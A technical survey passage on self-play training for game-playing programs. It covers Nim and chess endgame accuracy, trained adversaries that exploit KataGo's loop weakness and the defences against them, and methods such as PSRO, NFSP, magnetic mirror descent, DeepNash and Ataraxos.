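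Larger heaps require the same kind of count, applied to the ones in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary. The player to move loses if every column has an even number of ones, and otherwise wins. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Both columns contain two ones, so the player to move loses.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, distinguish between a *champion*, who gets the best result from the standard starting position, and an *expert*, who can find the best move in every position. They give the example of a starting position with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. Every later move removes one heap of one counter, so neither player has a real choice. A player who has memorised the first move is a champion but may be unable to judge any other position.

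Researchers trained an AlphaZero-style program with a recurrent network, a type that reads its input in sequence, on three Nim boards. The smallest had five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The second added a heap of 11, and the third added heaps of 11 and 13. On the smallest board, the network gave 97.9% probability to the correct first move, which removes the heap of nine. But when the heap of seven was reduced to five, it gave 97.4% to a losing move. The only winning move was to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The search tried that move only about nine times in more than 4 million simulations, because the network gave it almost no probability.

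On the largest board, the network's most probable move was hardly better than a random move. The value network's accuracy also fell, from about 90% with five heaps to just over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. But on the five-heap board, a program that called every position a win would also be right 90% of the time, because for any sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes the position lost. The move choices are therefore better evidence than the value accuracy.

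To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with tables on the five-heap board, so that learning about one position could not affect another. The tables' move accuracy rose to about 80%, twice the network's. Zhou and Riis also tried a version in which each heap belongs to one player and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. AlphaZero learned this strategy within ten rounds of training. Both results suggest that the counting rule is hard for the network to learn. But the version with separate heaps is a much easier game overall, and a different network might do better at ordinary Nim.

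Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that a network with a fixed number of layers and coarse weights that do not scale with the board cannot play every Nim position correctly on all board sizes. The proof covers a restricted mathematical model, and ordinary networks may not have this limit.

Giving the network the previous position can help. If that position had an even number of ones in every column, the player only has to correct the change the opponent just made. For example, if the opponent reduced a heap from 5 (101 in binary) to 2 (010), all three columns are now odd, and the network can compute this from that heap alone. In experiments with 20 heaps and known correct answers, a network learned to find such moves from two positions but did poorly with one. This does not guarantee that self-play would discover the rule. In Chomp, where a move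 can change many rows at once, Kong, Ram and Yu found that giving the network three recent positions did not improve it.

### Chess endgames against tablebases

Perfect play is known for chess endings, which offer a test closer to the games AlphaZero was designed for. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero with three- and four-piece tablebases. They used only positions where a wrong move could change the result, and tested a weak network from early in training and a strong one from much later.

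The table adds up their results for six types of four-piece ending, a total of 20.6 million positions.

| | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,581 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions and none in the three-piece endings. Further training and search both greatly reduced mistakes. Without search, the network made more mistakes in positions with an uncommon number of moves to a win. With 400 simulations, the remaining mistakes were all in positions where the win or loss was many moves away.

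Search can also replace a correct move with a wrong one. In one pawn ending, White wins by advancing the pawn two squares but only draws by moving the king to b3. The network gave the pawn move a probability of 35.6% and the king move 34.8%, but it gave the king move a higher value. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela chose the king move. The search found the win at about 2,200 simulations, and Leela played the pawn move from 2,700 onwards.

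Haque and colleagues counted any move that kept a winning position as correct, even if it made no progress. A program could therefore score perfectly and still draw the game by making too many moves without a capture or pawn move.

Researchers can also use tablebases to compare programs with very different designs. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) tested Leela and Stockfish on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish made them in 1.47% and 1.67%. Leela did better in most four-piece endings but worse in most five-piece ones, so the overall ranking depends on which endings the test includes. In the four types of position also tested with search, both programs made far fewer mistakes when they searched 400 nodes.

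Perfect or near-perfect play in these endings does not carry over to every position with more pieces. Zhou and Riis describe a game between Stockfish and Leela that reached a position with a forced checkmate in five moves. Leela's network gave the first move of the checkmate a probability of 16.5%, but Leela had not found the win after searching more than a million nodes. According to Zhou and Riis, a conventional chess search would find it almost at once.

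### Mistakes and exploitability

A player's mistake rate on test positions may differ from its mistake rate against a particular opponent. One mistake in 29,000 positions is very rare if the positions are chosen at random, but an opponent who knows where the mistake is can try to reach that position in every game. A single such weakness can make an otherwise strong player maximally exploitable, as in Timbers and colleagues' example of a chess player who loses to one clever line of play.

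A player's loss against a solver is only a lower bound on this exploitability. A solver chooses moves that are best against perfect play, and when several moves have the same value, it does not favor the one that this particular player answers badly. In a lost position, for example, MoHex treats all moves as equally good and sets no traps, whereas a best response to the player would set them. Finding more of the exploitability requires an opponent that learns the player's weaknesses.

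How training procedures rank can therefore depend on the measure. In Connect Four, AVI had more accurate values than AlphaZero with 512 simulations but lost to it narrowly in direct matches. AVI may be preferable for analysing positions, and AlphaZero for winning games if the extra computation is acceptable. A procedure meant to solve the game has to do well in positions its own games rarely reach, and strong results from the starting position are weak evidence that it does.

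## Opponents trained to beat a fixed player

Nobody can compute an exact best response to a strong chess or Go player, so researchers train an opponent to beat one particular player. They freeze that player so that it stops learning, then have a new program play against it and learn from the results. The new program's average score gives a lower bound on the frozen player's exploitability.

### What a win rate proves

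Freezing one player turns the game into a one-player problem, because the frozen player's replies become part of the rules. Suppose that six stones are left in the earlier game of taking one or two stones, and the new program is to move. The frozen player is perfect except that it takes two stones from a pile of four, when it should take one. Against perfect play the program would lose with either move, so a solver rates both the same. But taking two stones wins against this player, because it leaves four, the frozen player takes two, and the program takes the last two. A learner that tries both moves will discover this.

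Let b be the frozen policy for Black, w the trained opponent's policy for White, and v the value of the game for Black. No opponent does better than a best response, so

v − u(b, w) ≤ exploitability of b

Nobody knows v for full-size Go, but it cancels out if the trained opponent plays both colours equally often. If that opponent wins a share p of the games and there are no draws, the average exploitability of the frozen player's two policies is at least 2p − 1. A win rate of 97% gives a lower bound of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

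At a 50% win rate the bound is 0, which is uninformative because a copy of the frozen player would do as well. A lower win rate may only mean that the training failed, so a failed attack proves little about the player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, for example, simple attacks such as mirroring the opponent's moves almost never beat a version of KataGo that played without search, but a trained opponent beat the same version in all 1,048 test games.

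### A search that knows its opponent

Timbers and colleagues call their method for learning a best response ISMCTS-BR. In games of perfect information, it searches as AlphaZero does, except that on the opponent's turns it takes moves from the frozen player's policy instead of using the usual selection rule. In the example with six stones, an ordinary search would assume the correct reply to a pile of four and find no winning move, whereas a search that uses the frozen player's policy predicts the mistake. The learner's network then trains on the visit counts and game results, as in AlphaZero.

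Games with hidden information need another step before each simulation. The program uses the frozen player's policy and its moves so far to calculate the probability of each hidden situation, such as each possible hand of cards, and then samples one according to those probabilities.

Timbers and colleagues first tested the method on small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the board game Scotland Yard, where they could compute the exact best response. The method won 95% to 99.9% as much as that response would have won against players close to equilibrium.

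Results from a larger game illustrate why such figures are only lower bounds. In no-limit Texas hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet) against a reconstruction of the strong poker program Slumbot. An older method with hand-written poker knowledge had won 0.52 to 0.76 against the original Slumbot, but it won about 4 when its designers made it play passively in the first two betting rounds. A generally better method can therefore miss most of a player's exploitability.

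In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained opponents to beat two AlphaZero players that used 800 simulations per move. One player had learned its values from the final results of games, as usual, and the other from value estimates 25 moves later. The second player won about 77% of the games between them, but it seemed more exploitable, since trained opponents won about 40% of their games against it and 20% against the usual version. Timbers and colleagues conclude that choosing between two players by direct matches alone could favour the more exploitable one.

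Both win rates are below 50%, however, so neither gives a positive lower bound. Timbers and colleagues next trained the opponent against AlphaZero with a single simulation per move, then raised the number in steps to 800. This gradual increase in difficulty, known as a *curriculum*, brought the win rate to around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* interprets the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. Even 65% gives a positive bound of 0.3. The AlphaZero players had not changed, so the earlier win rates were low mainly because the attack was weaker.

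Training an opponent also takes a lot of compute. Each of these experiments used about 128 of Google's TPU chips just to generate games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less compute. It trains no new player and instead searches for varied situations in which an existing player, of any type, does badly. But such a situation matters for exploitability only if an opponent can bring it about.

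### The attack on KataGo

The best-known attack of this kind targeted KataGo, an AlphaZero-style program with its own additions. The Go experiments by Timbers and colleagues are therefore more direct evidence about AlphaZero.

The trained opponent, or *adversary*, could only make legal moves. During training and play it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. Its own network started from random weights and was smaller, with 6 blocks of 96 planes compared with KataGo's 40 blocks of 256. It learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

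The adversary's search used KataGo's raw network to predict KataGo's replies. A fully accurate prediction would have required running KataGo's whole search for every reply, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. The curriculum began with early KataGo checkpoints that played without search and ended with a late one that used 131,072 simulations per move.

The first adversary exploited the way games end. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, stones left on the board count even if they would be captured in continued play. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them, so it lost the points for that territory. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that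 stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost every game.

Training a new adversary against the protected version uncovered a more serious weakness. This adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a chain that loops back on itself. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game analysed by a Go expert, KataGo could have saved the loop as late as move 189, with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find.

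The attack also works without the added passing rule. The table gives the results against ordinary KataGo when the adversary uses 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attack's win rate at ten million simulations has a wide 95% range, about 58% to 84%, because it comes from only 50 games, but it still shows that a great deal of search does not stop the attack.

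Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary trained on less than 2% as many games, but many of them took a lot of computation because KataGo searched for so long. An earlier checkpoint, trained with about half as much computation as the final adversary, won 94% of games against the protected version at 4,096 simulations.

### A beginner that beats a superhuman program

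A novice on the research team beat the adversary, even though its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, which would make it by far the best Go player in the world. In over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Ratings based on ordinary matches would never have revealed this cycle, in which KataGo beats professionals, ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

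The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either program. These rates are low, but even top human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary's search was also still predicting KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted the opponents' moves.

Humans who understood the idea did much better. The Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 out of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based player on KGS. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. The same approach beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move, and other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. An attacker may therefore need access to one program to find a weakness,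 but not to use it against others.

Separately trained programs share this weakness, which suggests that it comes from something they have in common and not from an unlucky random seed. Other weaknesses are specific to particular checkpoints. One earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that chose random legal moves, but it became much harder to beat this way when it used at least four simulations per move.

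### Defences against known attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different version of the attack.

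Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. By then, KataGo had trained on more positions of this kind, which made up a few tenths of a percent of its starting positions.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. When KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. For the third defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, a transformer designed for images, and trained it from scratch through self-play.

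| Defended player | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, last adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
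| KataGo after nine rounds | Loop, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row was new. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so the adversary can rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

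After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds when it searched enough, and it was harder to attack than before. A newly trained adversary, which used less than 5% of its target's computation, was effective when KataGo ran 512 simulations but almost never won when it ran 4,096. The last adversary from the contest won 42% of games even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. This win rate is too low to give a positive bound on exploitability, but a sound Go player of KataGo's strength should almost never lose to such a crude strategy.

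Defending against one known attack took little computation. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that finding attacks faster could help, since KataGo could then train against many more of them. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning during an attack, whereas every attacker in the tests above faced a fixed target.

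### Possible causes

Self-play rarely reaches the positions that the adversaries create, and there is direct evidence that the player misjudges them as a result. In 250 games against the passing adversary, KataGo without search passed and lost in 247. After its last move it predicted, on average, a win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86. The adversary's own network had trained on such games and predicted their scores almost exactly, so the positions were not inherently too hard for a neural network to judge.

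Adding loop positions to KataGo's training also stopped the original loop attack. But training on hundreds of thousands of related games helped less against new variants than it should have if missing positions were the whole explanation. To a human, the variants that Tseng and colleagues found look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned answers to particular shapes without learning the general rule for when a loop is in danger.

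KataGo's developer suggested that convolution caused the weakness. A convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by passing information between neighbouring points, using a method that fails when the group is large and circular. The vision transformer can connect distant points directly, yet it lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it and 2.5% to the original adversary, which had never encountered it. A network can therefore have the weakness without convolution. A much deeper transformer or another design might still avoid it, because the transformer tested was weaker than KataGo and reached the level of top humans only with a large amount of search.

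Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program whose only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way may never have a reason to explore loops. But the transformer was also a neural network trained through self-play, so the experiment does not show whether the problem comes from self-play or from neural networks more generally. Separating the two would require an equally strong neural-network Go player trained in another way.

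KataGo fails to correct its network's mistakes because its search is limited. In eight of ten positions where it had chosen a losing move with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move with 500,000. But the adversary adapted to longer searches. In games that it won against KataGo with 10 million simulations, KataGo's last chance to save the game came on average about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games with 1,600. In all five positions tested from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion. Unlimited search would eventually find the right move, but no practical amount of search can make up for a network that is so confident in a wrong evaluation.

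### Exploiting agents from other training procedures

If playing only against oneself is part of the problem, training against a varied population might help. In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, Ding (2026) tests this in the fighting game *Street Fighter II*, with both players controlling Ryu. The experiments use a set of fighting games introduced in *FightLadder* (2024) and do not use tree search.

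Several two-player methods continued training from the same policy, which had been trained with PPO against the game's hardest built-in opponent. *League training* uses a group of agents that includes specialists in beating the others, and *PSRO* (policy-space response oracles) repeatedly adds a response to a mixture of earlier policies. To test each method, Ding froze the method's highest-rated policy for each side of the screen and trained a new PPO agent, the *exploiter*, to beat it.

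| Training method | Exploiter's win rate against the left player | Against the right player |
|---|---|---|
| Only against the built-in opponent | 99% | 99% |
| Two learners against each other | 96% | 91% |
| Two learners, one learning much more slowly | 96% | 90% |
| Against all past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |
| League training | 94% | 94% |

The exploiters won most of their games against every policy, so no policy was close to an equilibrium. Ding concludes that two-player methods such as PSRO and league training make policies more robust than training against the built-in opponent alone. The figures support this, but the improvement is small. Averaged over both sides, the exploiters won 92.5% of games against PSRO and 94% against the league, compared with 99% against the starting policy.

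The table gives little reason to prefer league training to having two independent learners play each other. The exploiters won 93.5% of matches against the independent learners, and results for the same method varied by up to five percentage points between seeds. The league had also trained for about 14 times as many steps. Its players were much stronger in ordinary matches, with the best left-side policy rated 1,682 Elo compared with 1,082 for the independent learners, but they were almost as easy for a trained exploiter to beat. Human players also beat the trained policies fairly consistently with a simple strategy of defending and timing low kicks well.

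As in Go, the win rates are lower bounds, and small differences between methods may reflect how well the exploiters happened to learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO might discover attacks like the loop during training and learn to resist them. The fighting-game results make this less certain, but they come from agents without search that often lost to the game's own built-in opponents. A fair test in Go would require a PSRO-trained player as strong as KataGo, and new adversaries with as much training against it as the earlier ones had against KataGo.

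## Other ways to train players

Other training procedures differ from AlphaZero in who the learner plays against, what it learns from and whether it searches. Most address games that AlphaZero was not designed for: those with hidden information, a shared goal or more than two players.

| Procedure | Opponent or partner in training | What the policy learns from | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Its current network | Visit counts from the search | In training and play |
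| MuZero | Its current network | Visit counts from the search | In training and play, with a learned model |
| Self-play with PPO | Its current policy | Whether moves did better than expected | None |
| Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) | Mostly the average of past play | Its own past best responses | None |
| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) | A mixture from a growing population | Results against that mixture | Not required |
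| League training | Present and past members of a group | Results against chosen members | Not required |
| Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) | Frozen partners from many runs | The shared score | None |
| Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) | Its current policy | Results, with a pull towards a reference policy | None |

MuZero is the closest to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the position after each move, while MuZero's search uses three learned functions. The first turns the current board or screen image into a list of numbers, the second predicts how this list changes after a move and what reward follows, and the third produces move probabilities and a value from the list. Training compares predictions several moves ahead with what happened in real games. The list must support accurate predictions, but people don't have to be able to read the board from it. MuZero therefore needs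 the real game only for playing, not for searching, so it can search in video games without a simulator.

### Positions without a value of their own

Hidden information causes problems that a better model of the rules cannot solve. Suppose Ann secretly writes down rock, paper or scissors, and Ben then chooses his move, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. If Ann writes rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20%, paper earns Ben 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. If she writes each equally often, every move earns him 0 on average. Ben's best move and the value of his position both depend on Ann's policy, although he sees the same thing in either case. In chess, a position has one value under perfect play, however the players reached it.

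Correct values are also not enough to choose a move. In equilibrium, Ann's three moves are all worth 0. If she looked one move ahead using these values, rock would seem as good as any other move, and she could write rock every time. But the values assume that Ben doesn't know which move she favours. Once he learns to expect rock, she loses every game. Ann has to mix her moves because her policy affects what Ben believes, and a search that treats each position separately misses this.

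### Learning from results without search

*Policy-gradient* methods raise the probability of moves that did better than expected and lower the probability of those that did worse. The difference between the actual and the expected result is the *advantage* A. PPO, the most widely used of these methods, also limits how far one round of training can change the policy. Let k be a move's new probability divided by its probability when the program played it. PPO maximises the average of

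min(k · A, clip(k) · A)

where clip(k) keeps k between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a successful move that had a probability of 0.20 brings no further gain once its probability reaches 0.24. PPO can learn mixed policies directly from results.

Plain self-play with a policy-gradient method can work very well even with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. The agent learned only from wins and losses, in seven days on four GPUs. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month test on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

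In other games, the same approach can produce cycles. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trained PPO agents on ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, with a memory of the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints from each run and played them against each other. An agent that trained only against its current self learned to beat its latest version but lost to many earlier ones. An agent that trained against all its past versions with equal probability beat most earlier checkpoints. Equal sampling favours early versions because they have been available the longest. When Hernandez and colleagues shifted the weight towards recent versions, however, the cycles returned. Each result comes from one run, which they describe as typical.

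### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

*Fictitious play*, a method from the 1950s, answers the average of everything the opponent has played so far. PSRO keeps the past policies separate and works out how to mix them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it in roughly this form:

1. Give each player a population with one policy, such as random play.
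2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and put the average scores in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in which each player chooses a policy, and compute a mixture for each player, for instance a Nash equilibrium.
4. For each player, train a new policy that scores as high as possible against the opponents' mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the populations and return to step 2, until new policies no longer gain anything.

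Suppose both players start with "always rock", naive self-play always answers the latest policy, and PSRO uses a Nash equilibrium in step 3. In fictitious play, if two answers are equally good, the player picks the one it has used less. The table gives exploitability in brackets.

| Round | Naive self-play | Fictitious play: shares of rock, paper, scissors | PSRO's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock (1) | 1, 0, 0 (1) | Rock (1) |
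| 2 | Paper (1) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 (1/2) | Paper (1) |
| 3 | Scissors (1) | 1/3, 2/3, 0 (1/3) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (0) |
| 4 | Rock (1) | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 (1/4) | Finished |
| 5 | Paper (1) | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 (1/5) | |
| 6 | Scissors (1) | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 (1/6) | |

In round 2, PSRO's population contains rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-move game is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. Once the population contains all three moves, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and no new policy can gain against it. Naive self-play finds the same three moves in the same order but does not keep the earlier ones, so it never converges.

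The choice of mixture in step 3 determines the method. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives naive self-play, as in the table, and equal weights give fictitious play. Using an equilibrium as the mixture gives *double oracle*, an older algorithm that PSRO extends to trained policies. Lanctot and colleagues warn that training only against an equilibrium leaves the new policy unprepared for situations that the equilibrium never reaches, so they give every policy in the population a minimum probability.

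PSRO had to collect every possible move before it solved rock-paper-scissors, which would be impractical in a large game. Lanctot and colleagues say there is evidence that the equilibria of many games need far fewer policies than the game allows. But step 4 is a full reinforcement-learning run, so even a few dozen rounds take a lot of computation. PSRO outputs a mixture of policies, and the player draws one at the start of each game and follows it to the end.

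### NFSP and leagues

NFSP adapts fictitious play to neural networks. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, gave each player two networks. One learns a best response to the opponent's play, and the other approximates the first network's average policy by learning to imitate its choices throughout training. At the start of each game, the player chooses the best response with probability 0.1 and the average policy otherwise.

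The 10% share matters because a player that always followed its average policy would never produce new best-response moves to add to that average. Raising the share to 50% stopped progress early. The memory for the average policy also has to represent all of training, and learning diverged when Heinrich and Silver kept only recent moves in it. With the original settings, exploitability in Leduc poker fell to 0.06, about what an exact version of fictitious play reaches after 1,000 passes through the whole game.

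Lanctot and colleagues found that in Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first, but NFSP's ended up lower. They suggest that NFSP can learn an accurate mixture at each decision, whereas PSRO mixes only complete policies. PSRO won more against a fixed set of weaker opponents, probably because it had trained specifically to beat other policies.

League training uses a broader range of opponents without solving for an equilibrium. Hernandez and colleagues describe two large systems that use past versions differently. The program that reached superhuman level in the team game *Dota 2* played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, favoring those from which it still had much to learn. AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in *StarCraft II*, also trained exploiters against particular members of the league. An exploiter can follow a strategy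 that would fail against all other players, because its purpose is to expose a weakness so that the main agents learn to fix it.

### Damping the cycles

Another way to stop the cycles is to change the update itself, so that no population is necessary. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* describes a method called magnetic mirror descent, which chooses the new policy π that maximises

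Σ_a π(a) q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, π_old)

Here q(a) is the value of move a against the current opponent, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ, and the third keeps it close to the previous policy.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and let η = 1. Without the pull (α = 0), the update gives 44%, 40% and 16%. With α = 1 and an equal mixture as the reference, it gives 39%, 37% and 24%. Near the equilibrium, both versions circle around it, but each step increases the distance by about 15% without the pull and reduces it by about 42% with it.

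The equal mixture is the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but not of most games, where a permanent pull towards it would keep the policy from reaching the equilibrium. R-NaD learns until the policy settles, makes that policy the new reference and starts again. Other methods keep the same reference but weaken the pull as training goes on. Both approaches are meant to make the final network itself a good policy, without averaging over past policies.

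DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces. DeepNash played without search. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts Stratego's possible game states at about 10^535 and reports that DeepNash reached third place on the Stratego site Gravon. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer says that before he played DeepNash, he had never seen or heard of a Stratego program that came close to beating an experienced human.

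The added components of these methods may be unnecessary, however. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* reports 7,000 training runs covering 350 combinations of settings, in which NFSP, PSRO, R-NaD and ESCHER failed to outperform PPO, its variant PPG and magnetic mirror descent in exploitability. PPO already has similar components, since it limits each update and usually adds a bonus for spreading probability over several moves, which favours policies closer to choosing all moves with equal probability.

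The paper suggests that PPO did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers expected it to fail and tuned it poorly, for instance with too small a bonus. A small bonus may also explain some of the cycling that Hernandez and colleagues saw, since theirs had a weight of only 0.01. The paper's five games are small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly, so PSRO or leagues might still help in much larger ones. But in the *Street Fighter II* experiments described earlier, trained exploiters beat league and PSRO agents almost as often as they beat agents from simpler self-play.

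### Ataraxos: self-play and search in Stratego

DeepNash avoided search because Stratego hides so much information, but Ataraxos added it back. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. This is the first superhuman result in the game.

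One network arranges the pieces at the start and another chooses the moves. Both learn through self-play, with updates similar to magnetic mirror descent and a pull that weakens during training. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening it too slowly left the program underdeveloped, while weakening it too fast brought quick progress but made play predictable. That predictability limited later learning and often made the program easy to exploit. A third network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what is visible during a game.

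Before each move, Ataraxos searches as follows:

1. The third network draws possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays from these arrangements to a limited depth, using the move network for both sides.
3. It averages the network's values for the positions it reaches.
4. It makes one more damped update to the policy for the current decision and draws its move from the result.

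Ataraxos's search improves a mixed policy instead of looking for a single best move. In the match, it played out 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves deep, in about 1.26 seconds per move. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, relies on the board being fully visible.

Training took one week on 16 H100 GPUs, plus four days on four GPUs for the network that predicts hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main training run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's and used 1/30 as many games. The same techniques produced a superhuman player for Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego. They also produced the best programs so far for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third.

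A score of 85% over 20 games makes it very unlikely that Niemeijer was the stronger player under the match conditions, but it does not measure exploitability. Ataraxos predicts hidden pieces as if its opponent played like Ataraxos, so an opponent who arranges pieces unusually could make these predictions wrong. To reduce this risk, Sokota and colleagues randomly switch off parts of the prediction network during training, a standard technique that helps networks handle unfamiliar cases.

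### Incompatible conventions

When players share a goal, two good policies can fail together. Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor and each can keep left or right. They score 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide. Every training run will produce a convention, but it may be left in about half the runs and right in the other half. Partners from the same run always score 1, while partners from different runs score 0.5 on average. Garrido-Merchán explains that the usual shortcut of treating the team as a single decision-maker hides this problem, because it gives the right optimal score but doesn't determine which of several optimal combinations the players will choose. The problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium policies from different runs are interchangeable.

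Cross-play reveals it. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of independent agents several times with only the seed changed, then combined the first player from each run with the second player from every run. If D is the average combined score of partners from the same run and O is the average for partners from different runs, the proportional loss is

(D − O) / D

The underlying effect is called *joint-policy correlation*. The table compares independent learners with a version of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies in parallel. Players score in laser tag by hitting each other with a beam, and in gathering by collecting apples. In pathfinding, both score when both reach their destinations.

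| Task | Independent, same run | Independent, different runs | Loss | PSRO version, same run | PSRO version, different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | None |

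When agents played with the partners they had trained with, independent learners scored higher than the PSRO version in all four tasks, so an evaluation within each run would favour them. With unfamiliar partners on the larger laser-tag map, the PSRO version scored almost three times as much as the independent learners. Agents see only part of that map, so a policy may depend heavily on where its usual partner tends to go. Gathering and pathfinding need little coordination, and the PSRO version scored somewhat lower in those tasks without any benefit.

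Most of the improvement came from the first few levels. On the larger laser-tag map, three levels reduced the loss to 24.6%, five to 15.6% and ten to 15.0%.

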